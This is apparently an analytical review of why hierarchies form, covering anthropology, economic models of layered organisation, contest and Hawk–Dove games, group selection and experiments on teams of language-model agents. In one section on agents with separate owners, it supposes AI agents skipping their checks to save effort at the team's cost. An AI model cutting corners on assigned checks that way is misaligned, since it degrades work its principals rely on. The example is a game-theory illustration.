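Larger societies tend to have more layers of government. Powers and colleagues cite a worldwide historical database that shows this pattern, and settlements at Mesa Verde in the south-western United States, where signs of hierarchy increased with population. But the relationship is much clearer across very different population sizes than within a narrow range. In data on 24 societies that Johnson reanalysed, the correlation between population and the number of types of political official was 0.905 overall (using logarithms of both). Among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people, it was −0.019. That size range is close to the one in which the models' groups become hierarchical, although ten societies are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

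Seasonal leadership is better evidence because we can compare the same people in different circumstances. Plains Indian bands elected a chief when they gathered for summer buffalo hunts, and leaders emerged among the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego when people gathered to feed on whales. The type of work can matter as well as the number of people. In Lamalera, Indonesia, a manager coordinates each boat's whale hunt, but smaller-scale fishing there has no such role. These cases suggest that people accept leaders for particular tasks, but they don't explain how a temporary leader becomes a permanent ruler.

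*The Standard Model, the Maximalists and the Minimalists* discusses the Trypillia mega-sites, huge prehistoric settlements in eastern Europe with no known material trace of the hierarchy that scalar stress would predict. By Johnson's reasoning, 500 houses in use at once would have needed four levels of decision-making, so the article favours a much smaller population organised by neighbourhood. That may be right, but the estimate can't be used as evidence for scalar stress, because it was chosen on the assumption that scalar stress limits settlement size.

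Irrigation doesn't always require central management either. Hooper and colleagues describe a review by the archaeologist Timothy Earle, who found that very large systems could grow piece by piece and households could maintain them without a central manager. A powerful leader seemed necessary only for defence, allocating water and settling disputes. This fits the idea that agreement is harder to organise than labour, but weakens the claim that large projects need someone in charge of construction.

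Powers and Lehmann cite the Purrón dam in prehispanic Mexico as an example of the move towards despotism. Archaeological evidence suggests that an ambitious faction organised its construction, the population grew, and the faction then directed a larger workforce to expand the dam. Elites later traded surpluses they controlled for prestige goods. This order of events matches the model, but one site can't show that people followed the faction because they expected to benefit.

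The evidence on leaving has the same weakness. Early states arose in Peru's narrow farming valleys, where it was hard to move away, but less readily in the Amazon basin, where farmland was plentiful. In Egypt, deserts on both sides of the Nile made it hard to escape the pharaohs. These cases support the prediction that rulers take more when their subjects have nowhere else to go, but theories of hierarchy by force make the same prediction, because people who can't easily leave a useful leader can't easily escape a conqueror either.

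## Layers that divide work and information

Leaders save time when members of a group disagree. But a group whose members all want the same result may still need layers, because nobody can process all the information or talk to everyone else. The resulting hierarchy divides the work, and those at the top don't need power to punish.

### Systems made of nearly separate parts

The economist Herbert Simon gave a general argument for layers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer interrupts, whatever the watchmaker is assembling falls apart. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts as a single unit. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption undoes only a little work. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, Hora needs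 about 1,170 steps per watch and Tempus needs about 2.3 million.

Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. In one of his examples, a building has several cubicles in each room, and heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room but slowly through the walls to other rooms. An engineer needs only a room's average temperature to predict how it will affect the next room over a day. Similarly, a manager who coordinates nearly separate teams can work from a summary of each.

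Dividing a group into teams reduces communication. If 100 people all have to talk to one another, there are 4,950 pairs. If they instead talk within ten teams of ten, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives, there are 495. But this works only if teams need just summaries of each other's work. When each person's work depends on the details of everyone else's, the representatives have to pass on all those details and become a bottleneck.

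### Adding up 64 numbers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to reach a decision.

The table compares three ways to add 64 numbers when a processor can add one number to its running total per step. The last column covers a different task, choosing the best of 64 options when each comparison of two options has a 10% chance of error.

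| | Steps until the answer | Steps of work in total | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One processor** | 64 | 64 | 14% |
| **Eight workers and a supervisor** | 16 | 72 | 42% |
| **Eight processors in Radner's fastest tree** | 11 | 71 | 47% |

Eight workers, adding in parallel, take 8 steps to add eight numbers each. The supervisor then takes another 8 steps to add their subtotals, so each layer is idle half the time.

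Radner's fastest tree wastes less time, as Schulte and Grüner (2003) explain in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*. All eight processors start by adding the original numbers. Four of them then add another processor's subtotal to their own, two of those four do the same, and one of those two finishes the sum. With $P$ processors and $N$ numbers, this takes $N/P + \log_2 P$ steps. With 64 numbers, going from eight processors to 64 would shorten the delay only from 11 steps to 7.

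Layers save time here but slightly increase the total work. They can also reduce the effect of mistakes. A single processor that looks through 64 options often discards the best one, because an option it sees early has to win dozens of comparisons. Schulte and Grüner proved that Radner's tree chooses the best option more often than two hierarchies with a more regular structure, whatever the error rate.

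These savings are possible only when processors can split up a task and combine the results in any grouping, as they can when adding numbers or finding the largest. Processors can't split up a plan this way if each step depends on the result of the one before.

Speed also matters more when conditions keep changing, since an answer that takes 16 steps is of little use if the numbers change every ten steps. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* found that the best hierarchies become smaller and less centralised as the environment changes faster. Faster processing makes them larger and more centralised, which fits with what *From AGI to ASI* suggests, that AI collectives could use more centralised planning.

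### Questions that go up and instructions that come down

In a 2000 paper, the economist Luis Garicano argued that organizations have layers because learning takes effort. In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the hardest ones further up.

Suppose 1,000 workers each meet one problem a day. Of these problems, 90% are routine, 9% are hard and 1% are very hard. Dealing with a colleague's question takes a tenth of a day, even for someone who doesn't know the answer. If the workers have learned to solve only the routine problems, together they pass on 100 questions a day, enough to occupy ten specialists. The specialists solve the 90 hard problems and pass on the ten very hard ones, which are enough to occupy one expert.

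If it takes one week to learn the routine problems, five to learn the hard ones and 20 to learn the very hard ones, this firm spends 1,070 weeks on training. Teaching everyone everything would take 26,000 weeks. Without the middle layer, all 100 questions would go to people who can solve both hard and very hard problems. The firm would need ten of them, and their training would take 250 weeks instead of the 70 it takes to train ten specialists and one expert.

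The people at the top of this hierarchy answer questions and don't have to give orders. Copies of one AI model have the same knowledge, so Garicano's argument applies to them less directly. It still applies if knowledge is expensive to use, for example when a small, cheap model does the routine work and passes hard problems to a larger one.

Each layer can also lose part of an instruction, a drawback that the economist Oliver Williamson analysed in 1967 as "control loss". If 90% of an instruction survives each level, $0.9^5$ or about 59% survives five. A worker who would produce 1.5 times their wage by following instructions perfectly would then produce only 0.89 times their wage, so the firm would lose money even before paying any managers.

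A wider span of control reduces the number of levels. If each manager supervises five people, an organization needs five levels below the top to reach 3,125 workers. If each supervises 15, three levels are enough for 3,375 workers, and 73% of the instruction reaches them. But each manager then has less time for each subordinate.

Williamson's calculation assumes that every level distorts the message and nobody corrects it. Workers who can read the original instruction avoid much of the loss. Software agents can easily pass on an exact copy, though they may still misunderstand it.

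### Layers that form without a designer

Layers can also evolve when connections are costly. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, simulated the evolution of small neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units. Each network had to work out one yes-or-no answer from eight inputs. One solution has three stages:

1. For each of four pairs of inputs, check whether both are on.
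2. Pair up the four results, and check whether exactly one in each pair is true.
3. Check whether both of those results are true.

A network's score depended only on its final answers, so it could also solve the problem without these stages. Although the problem was hierarchical, the networks didn't become hierarchical when selection favoured only correct answers. They did when it also favoured fewer connections. The networks selected for both solved more of the intermediate steps separately, found a full solution in fewer generations, and adapted faster to new problems that shared some of the same steps.

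Part of the explanation is that networks with fewer connections tend to be more hierarchical, even without selection. Mengistu and colleagues found this tendency in thousands of randomly generated networks.

Selection in this experiment acted on whole networks. The units had no payoffs of their own, so none could gain by dropping a connection that the rest of the network needed.

In *Hierarchical Self-Organization of Non-Cooperating Individuals* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2013), each individual has its own score. In every round, individuals guess the state of a changing environment. Each knows how often it guesses correctly by itself but has to learn how reliable the others are.

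An individual with ability $a$ asks about $k(1-a)$ others for advice. If $k$ is 10, someone who is right 80% of the time asks two others, and someone who is right 30% of the time asks seven. Individuals ask those whose past advice has been most reliable, but each adviser can accept only a few followers. Advisers pass on their guesses from the previous round, and each individual combines this advice with its own guess, giving more weight to more reliable sources.

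Nepusz and Vicsek found that individuals formed chains of leaders and followers several levels deep, and guessed correctly more often than they would have alone. This required four conditions: a changing environment, differences in ability, trust based on past performance, and a limit on connections. Without the limit, for example, everyone could copy the best guesser directly, and intermediate levels would be unnecessary.

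The individuals are "non-cooperating" in the sense that each tries only to raise its own score. But their interests don't conflict, because one individual's correct guess takes nothing from anyone else. Advisers also always pass on their real guesses. If they were competing for the same food, a good guesser might gain by misleading its followers.

### Measurements on teams of AI agents

Researchers can now test different structures directly by giving the same task to differently organised teams of language models. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe an experiment at Google with five structures:

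- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system combines their answers at the end.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task as equals.
- **Centralised:** an "orchestrator" divides up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to one another.

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. Teams typically had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised version. All structures had the same tools and roughly the same total computing budget.

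The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative difference in success rate for two kinds of team. For example, centralised teams succeeded on 63% of the financial tasks, 81% more than the single agent's 35%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial research** | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | −11% | −1% |
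| **Web research** | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| **Crafting items in Minecraft** | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| **Fixing software** | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34% | +2% | −19% |

Decentralised teams did better than a single agent by 6% on office tasks, 9% on web research and 75% on financial research. They outperformed centralised teams on office tasks and web research, but did slightly worse than them on financial research. Averaged over all the tasks and team structures, teams did about as well as a single agent.

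The two extremes fit Radner's condition that processors must be able to split the task. In financial research, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, though only the crafting agent's work was necessary. The messages between them used computing budget that a single agent could have spent on the task.

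Communication also grew quickly with team size. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a decentralised team of three took 26. The fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten.

The study's most robust statistical result was that teams rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that better models will need teams less for the same work, though people may then give them harder work.

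Kim and Liu also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. They argue that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread.

These figures are estimates, based on logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The differences in how often the agents failed were much smaller. Across all the tasks, single agents failed 53% of the time, centralised teams 54%, and independent teams 63%, which is about 1.2 times the single-agent rate, not 17 times. Checking does seem to help teams, but the evidence for an orchestrator is much weaker than the larger figures suggest, since decentralised teams, which failed 52% of the time, did slightly better than centralised ones.

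In web research, centralised teams did better with a weak orchestrator in charge of strong workers than with a strong orchestrator in charge of weak workers. This held in all three model families.

### Agents that choose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares ways of assigning roles across more than 25,000 task runs, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the centralised version, a coordinator gives every agent a role, and they all work at the same time. In the sequential version, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each sees what the earlier agents produced, then chooses a role or sits out.

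With 16 agents per team, the sequential version scored 12 to 14% higher than the version with a coordinator for all three models in this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.875 compared with 0.767.

Giving agents more freedom didn't always help. In a smaller test, agents that chose their roles all at once, knowing only who had done what in earlier tasks, scored 0.50, compared with 0.64 for teams with a coordinator and 0.72 for teams that worked in sequence. The agents that chose at once often duplicated one another's roles, which agents working in sequence could avoid.

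In a test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when the agents organised themselves freely than when they had fixed roles, while GLM-5, a weaker model, scored 9.6% lower. Yet GLM-5 was one of the three models that did better in the sequential version than with a coordinator. This suggests that it could choose suitable roles as long as it had a fixed order and could see the others' work.

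The sequential version is slower, because 16 agents need 16 turns, whereas a coordinator can assign the roles in one turn and have everyone else work in the next. Dochkina's result therefore doesn't contradict Radner's, which is mainly about delay. Some layers also formed without a coordinator, but the longest chain of dependence between agents increased only from one level to two as teams grew from 4 agents to 64. The tasks were artificial, and other language models graded the answers, so the advantage may differ in real work.

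### A market instead of a manager

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the orchestrator with an auction. At each step, agents that recognise a situation they can handle bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent acting when the task earns a reward collects it. Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce modified copies.

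Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4 to work on a problem, and they earn a reward of 10 for solving it. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier, so it also gains 1. The verifier pays 4 and collects the reward, so it gains 6. The planner and executor earn income only if they leave the task in a state that the next agent will pay to take over, so the payments pass some of the credit for success back to earlier steps.

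In Qi and colleagues' experiments, agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9% across runs on mathematics problems, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent using the same model. Qi and colleagues emphasise the best run, in which the limited agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. In financial research, the market averaged 52.5% with each agent holding only one of four tools, against 45.0% for a single agent with all four. Without the auction the market averaged 48.0%, so bidding accounted for only part of the gain.

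Although this system has no manager, its designers set the rent, the rewards and the rules for new agents' bids. An agent's bid stays fixed for life, and its wealth mainly determines whether it survives and reproduces. If agents could choose their bids, an executor with no rivals could bid close to zero. The planner would then lose almost 2 on every task and eventually go bankrupt, leaving the executor without plans to carry out.

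### One owner or many

In all these AI experiments, the researchers set the rules and ran every agent. The results therefore show which structure works best for a single owner, but not whether it would be an equilibrium among agents with separate interests, who might gain by leaving or by doing their jobs badly.

Suppose nine agents with different owners form a team of eight workers and a supervisor. Together they earn 180 a day, while each would earn 10 alone. If they share equally, each gets 20 and nobody wants to leave.

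But each agent may still have a reason to work carelessly. Suppose that skipping its checks saves an agent 2 but lowers the team's earnings by 9. The agent bears only a ninth of that loss, which is 1, so it gains 1 overall. If all nine do this, the team earns 99, and each agent ends up with 13, including the 2 it saved, instead of 20. They still do better than they would alone, so the team stays together, but its members are in a social dilemma. A single owner of all nine agents wouldn't choose this, since it would lose 81 to save 18.

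A single owner can also drop a structure as soon as something better is available. If a new model can do the whole job alone, the owner can shut down the other agents. Separate owners may find it harder to change. If all their software sends reports in the supervisor's format, an owner who is the only one to switch to a better format will produce reports that nobody else can read. The old arrangement can then last even if everyone would gain by switching together.

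## Contest, coercion and unequal power

A hierarchy can leave everyone in a group better off when its leaders shorten arguments or its layers divide the work. It can also last when those at the bottom gain nothing from it, as long as resisting would leave them worse off.

### Fighting over a prize

Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove game models two animals that want the same food, mate or territory. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes threats but retreats if the other attacks, and two Doves share the prize. Suppose the prize adds 4 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages $(4-10)/2 = -3$.

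| | The other is a Hawk | The other is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

The best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, so this isn't a social dilemma. If a share $x$ of the population are Hawks, Hawks average $4-7x$ and Doves average $2-2x$, which are equal when $x$ is 0.4. Hawks spread when they are rarer than that and decline when they are more common, so the population settles at 40% Hawks from any mixed starting point. Everyone then averages 1.2, compared with 2 if all were Doves.

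A visible difference between the animals can end the fighting. Suppose they can see which of them is larger, and they all follow the rule "fight if you are larger, retreat if you are smaller". Size doesn't affect who would win a fight. A larger animal that broke the rule would get 2 instead of 4, and a smaller one would get −3 instead of 0, so the rule is evolutionarily stable. Because no animal gets hurt, the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2.

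But an animal that is smaller than all the others gets 0 every time. It would average 1.2 in a population without the rule, but it can't bring that about by fighting alone. The result is a pecking order, a hierarchy over enforcement in a narrow sense. Each animal can make those below it back down, but doesn't direct their work or make decisions for the group.

The opposite rule, by which the smaller animal takes the prize, is just as stable if size makes no difference in a fight. If the larger animal wins with probability $p$, it averages $14p-10$ from fighting, so it will defy that rule if it wins more than 71% of fights. Convention alone can therefore determine rank, but only among fairly evenly matched animals.

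Grewal's *Cooperation versus Dominance Hierarchies in Animal Groups* (2012) analysed a version of the game in which animals differ in size. Sharing never emerged under either the test for evolutionary stability or the replicator dynamics. Grewal then built a different model, in which animals update their strategies as they interact, and it produced sharing in some circumstances and dominance in others.

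### Fewer Hawks in small groups

The 40% figure assumes that animals meet at random in a large population. In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies as modeled by the hawk-dove game*, Lin and Schank (2022) simulated animals that played only within their own group. Offspring stayed in the group, which split in two when it reached a maximum size. With a prize worth 6 and an injury worth −12, the standard prediction is 50% Hawks. When the maximum size was between 12 and 20, only 10 to 12% were Hawks. The share rose with group size but was still below 50% when groups could grow to 80.

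A likely reason is that small groups come to differ by chance, so Hawks often end up with other Hawks and have few offspring. The effect depends on offspring staying in the group where they were born. In a version where the predicted share of Hawks was 75%, small groups had more Hawks than predicted when over 70% of offspring moved to a random group.

Lin and Schank treat a low share of Hawks as a sign of an egalitarian society, but this is only partly right because the simulated animals can't tell one another apart and so can't form ranks. A group of only Hawks would be violent, but no member would outrank another. The simulations support the idea that small groups fight less, which is not quite the same as being more equal.

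### When a balance between equals collapses

People and states that use resources to make weapons have less left for producing anything else. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses "anarchy" for a system in which each side decides how much to arm without regulation from above. Such a system can be orderly, with each side holding and defending its own resources.

Economists describe the fight with a contest function. If the two sides spend $G_1$ and $G_2$ on weapons, a common form gives side 1 this chance of winning:

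$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}.$$

Here $m$ is the decisiveness parameter. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59% of the time if $m$ is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 80% if it is 2. If neither side minds risk, $p_1$ can also stand for the share of the goods that side 1 gets in a settlement.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. The first is that $m$ is low enough for extra fighting effort to bring strongly diminishing returns. Suppose two sides always put the same fraction of their holdings into weapons, and each contest divides everything between them according to the formula. If $m$ is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 after one contest and 1.4 to 1 after two. If $m$ is 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 21 to 1 after five contests.

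The second condition is that each side's income stays above what it needs to survive. A model in *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) shows why this can fail. Each side divides its resources between weapons and goods, and the winner of the contest gets all the goods. If two equally productive sides have 100 units each, each does best to put $100m/(1+m)$ units into weapons.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Each side spends on weapons | Each side has left to consume |
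|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 33 | 67 |
| **1** | 50 | 50 |
| **2** | 67 | 33 |

If each side needs 40 to survive, the balance fails in the last row. Adding rivals has a similar effect. With five equal sides and $m$ at 0.5, each would be left with 33 instead of 67. A poorer environment makes this worse because it leaves each side with less above the minimum.

In Hirshleifer's account, either hierarchy or "amorphy" can replace anarchy. Under amorphy, nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as among fish that feed on the move in the open sea. So hierarchy may not follow even where a balance among equals is bound to collapse.

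### Why the less productive side may win

A side that is bad at producing goods gives up fewer of them for each weapon it makes. Suppose side 1 can turn each unit of resources into four units of goods and side 2 can turn each unit into only one. If both have 100 units of resources and $m$ is 1, side 1 puts about 42 into weapons and side 2 puts in about 83. Side 1 then makes 233 of the 250 units of goods but gets only a third of the total, or 83, while side 2 gets 167.

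Skaperdas compares this with the steppe peoples who repeatedly conquered richer, settled states, but warns against taking the result literally. The side with more resources can have more power under other assumptions about production or risk.

The two sides can reach this outcome without war. If war would destroy a fifth of the goods, side 1 could expect only 67 from fighting and side 2 could expect 133. Both sides do better under any division of the 250 that gives each more than it could expect from fighting, so the productive side may pay tribute every year. War is still possible if the sides disagree about their chances of winning. The tribute can be stable, but it depends on weapons that reduce what the two sides have to share.

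### Peace without an enforcer

If each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their weapons, complete disarmament can't last, because a side with a single weapon is certain to beat a side with none. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this with a case where the chance of winning depends on the difference between the sides' weapons. In that case, an unarmed side has a fair chance against a lightly armed one.

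Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that conflict isn't inevitable even if two sides meet only once and nobody enforces agreements. Suppose two equally productive sides have 100 units each and neither has weapons. If one side turns one unit into weapons, total output falls from 200 to 199, and that side bears half of the loss. It gains only if the weapons raise its share of the output by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If weapons are less effective than that, both sides stay unarmed.

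Skaperdas also found that cooperation is compatible with one side dominating the other. Suppose that, for the unequal producers in the last example, a first unit of weapons raises its owner's share by 0.15 percentage points and each further unit adds less. With a total output of 500, the first unit gains its owner 0.75. Side 1 would lose 2 by making it and side 2 would lose only 0.5, so only side 2 arms. Side 2 does best to spend about 74 of its 100 units on weapons, and it takes 61% of what the two produce. Side 1 still has no reason to arm, because it would lose more than it gained from each unit it diverted from production.

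Full cooperation without enforcement requires weapons to be ineffective for both sides. If weapons are worth making for only one side, the result is peaceful but unequal.

### How inequality undermines reciprocity

The earlier results on repeated games assumed that each player could hurt the others as much as they could hurt that player. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, dropped this assumption. In their public goods game, player $i$ receives an endowment $e_i$ each round, and the pot multiplies that player's contributions by a productivity $r_i$. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if every player with something to contribute meets this condition:

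$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{(n-r_i)\,e_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} r_j e_j}.$$

The right side is what player $i$ saves by withholding a contribution for one round, divided by what that player gains from the others' contributions in one round. A rich player saves a lot by withholding and has little to lose from a poor partner's retaliation. If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, cooperation is impossible at any $\delta$ once one of them receives more than 80% of the total endowment.

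Hauser and colleagues tested five cases, and the last column shows the minimum $\delta$ that the formula gives for each.

| Case | Endowments | Productivities | Minimum $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full equality** | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| **Unequal endowments** | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| **Unequal productivities** | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| **More for the productive player** | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
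| **More for the unproductive player** | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible |

Inequality helps cooperation in the fourth case because the productive player gets back 95% of each contribution and so has little to gain by withholding. The unproductive player is more tempted to withhold but has a smaller endowment to keep, and loses a lot if the richer player retaliates. For these productivities, cooperation is easiest when the productive player has about 69% of the total endowment.

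Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. The pairs produced the largest gains when the more productive player had the larger endowment. In these pairs, most of the richer players matched the fraction their partner gave, even though this meant contributing three times as much. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, that player often matched only the absolute amount, and cooperation soon broke down.

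In the contest between unequal producers, the less productive side ended up with two thirds of the goods. If those holdings became the endowments in a repeated public goods game, the situation would resemble the last row of the table. Coercion can therefore produce the kind of inequality that makes later voluntary cooperation hardest.

### Spreading without being stable

*The Spread of Inequality* (Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman, 2011) suggests that unequal societies became common without offering their members any advantage. In its simulations, egalitarian societies shared food equally, while the upper classes in stratified societies took more. In a constant environment, egalitarian populations usually settled at a steady size, but stratified populations never did, because the upper classes kept thriving and having children even as food ran out. Stratified populations also crashed more often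 and were more likely to die out.

But when one of these crises hit a stratified population, some of its members left for an empty site and took their class system with them. Stratified societies therefore filled the empty land faster, even though they were smaller on average.

Stratified societies were more likely to survive when food supplies varied from year to year. For example, if 100 people need one unit of food each and there are only 80 units, equal shares leave everyone short. A class system can let the society survive by feeding some people fully while others, mostly from the lower classes, starve.

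These results suggest that we can't infer that hierarchy is a stable equilibrium just because it is common, since instability made hierarchy spread in a constant environment. But the simulations kept the classes in place by moving people into any class that had shrunk. When Rogers and colleagues stopped doing this, the lower classes died out one by one, and the single class that remained behaved like an egalitarian society. The model therefore explains how stratification might spread, but not why the lower classes accept it.

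### Coalitions against a leader

Weaker members can sometimes join forces against a stronger one. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated 15 males who all wanted to dominate and hated being dominated. A coalition's strength was the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, which represented how well the members could use gossip to plan together. If the members' strengths add up to 4 and the strongest individual has a strength of 0.6, the whole group can overpower him once $\gamma$ is above 0.15.

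As $\gamma$ rose, the simulated group switched suddenly from rule by one individual to rule by a coalition of all 15. At first the group alternated between the two, because an unusually strong individual could still take over in his prime, but above about $\gamma = 0.35$ the coalition was permanent. Coalitions of intermediate size never ruled, since adding another member to a small group almost always made it stronger. But the formula also makes coordination harder as a coalition grows, so with members of equal strength, a coalition is strongest at 150 members.

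In the model, selfish individuals have a reason to want equality, but the free-rider problem remains. Calmettes and Weiss tested the effect of free riding by multiplying each possible coalition's strength by a random number between 0 (everyone shirks) and 1 (nobody does). Equality still emerged, but the winning coalition's number was always above 0.95. In effect, the simulation kept drawing coalitions until it found one with hardly any free riders.

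### The position can outlast the leader

A leader may also fall without anyone organising against them. Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022), in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, simulated 50 identical people who traded status, meaning control over things like food, land or authority. Each person chose three partners, and others could choose them too. Each round, every pair pooled some of their status, and the chosen partner took a share $q$ of it. People sometimes replaced their least valuable partner with a random new one.

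When $q$ was low, no leader emerged. At a $q$ of 0.532, barely more than an even split, there was exactly one high-status leader 98% of the time, but each leader lasted on average only 0.35% of the simulation before being replaced. With a higher $q$, one person stayed in charge almost permanently, and at still higher values a second leader joined the first.

A hierarchy can thus be stable even when everyone's position in it can change. If leaders change often, those at the bottom at least have a chance of rising. In the model by Bryden and colleagues, leaders also became permanent at lower values of $q$ when each person had more relationships. They haven't tested the model against data. Nobody in it can use force, so it applies better to patronage than to conquest.

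### Pecking orders among artificial agents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues found in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that learning programs can form pecking orders too. They trained 300 populations of six agents on a version of Hawk–Dove using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. When one agent played Hawk and the other Dove, the Hawk got 5 and the Dove got −2. Two Doves got 0 each, and two Hawks got −10 each.

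All six agents used the same learning method, but they came to play Hawk against some opponents and Dove against others. The 300 populations settled on 248 different pecking orders, so who ended up on top was arbitrary. Making it harder for agents to recognise their opponents weakened the pecking orders.

The agents also passed their order on to newcomers. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the typical new group reproduced 80% of the old relationships among the four newcomers' positions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Any newcomer who defied a higher-ranked agent risked a payoff of −10, so the experienced agents enforced the order by continuing to play Hawk.

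These agents had few alternatives to a pecking order. Two agents could have averaged 1.5 each by taking turns as Hawk, but each agent saw only its opponent's identity, not what had happened before. The experiment shows that a hierarchy can emerge without anyone programming it in, but not that agents with better memories would choose one.

In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (February 2026), Mao and Tino simulated a hierarchy in which rank reinforces itself over generations. The agents gather food in groups of three. Those with more ability are more likely to lead, take a larger share of the food and have more offspring. Children mostly inherit the ability of the stronger parent. For example, parents with abilities of 100 and 110 have a child with 109.5, apart from random mutations.

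Clear layers of leaders and followers formed reliably only when mutations were large. The size of the initial differences between agents had little effect on the final result. This is probably because the inheritance rule makes descendants more and more alike, so without new mutations the differences that rank depends on soon disappear.

Mao and Tino built the advantages of rank into the simulation, which weakens it as evidence that hierarchy is inevitable. An agent's ability also stays fixed for life, so leading doesn't make it a better leader. Rank reinforces itself only through food and offspring, and a follower can't rise by learning.

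## Selection between groups and among agents that copy themselves

An altruist does worse than the selfish members of its own group. Altruists can still become more common overall if groups with many of them grow faster than groups with few. The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued in the 1960s that cooperation spreads because cooperative groups are fitter than selfish ones. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out that his argument does not account for selfish members outcompeting cooperators inside every group, including the successful ones.

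### Selection inside groups and between them

George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on evolutionary stability, found an equation that counts both effects. Let $p_g$ be the share of cooperators in group $g$ and $W_g$ its members' average number of offspring. For each individual, let $w$ be its number of offspring and $z$ be 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall share of cooperators, $\Delta\bar p$, satisfies

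$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar p \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(W_g,\,p_g)}_{\text{between groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,\,z)\big]}_{\text{within groups}},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of offspring in the whole population. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For altruism, the first term can be positive, while the second is negative.

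Suppose two groups have 100 members each. A member's number of offspring is 2 plus 3 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if the member cooperates.

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after | Group size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 80% | 75.6% | 360 |
| **Second group** | 20% | 13.3% | 240 |
| **Both together** | 50% | 50.7% | 600 |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall. The between-group term is 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.02, by the average of 3 offspring gives the overall rise of 0.7 percentage points.

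The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate. After five generations, fewer than half the members cooperate, even in the first group. For the gain to last, some process has to keep making the groups different from one another, such as founding new groups from a few similar individuals.

The Price equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for selfish populations as well as cooperative ones. A biologist could describe the same change as kin selection, since cooperation spreads here exactly when Hamilton's rule holds with a relatedness of 0.36.

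To predict when cooperation wins, a model has to specify how groups form and die. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak did this in 2006. In their model, individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and offspring stay in their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size $n$ occasionally splits in two, and a random group then dies, so the number of groups stays at $m$. If splits are rare and payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, selection favours cooperators when

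$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}.$$

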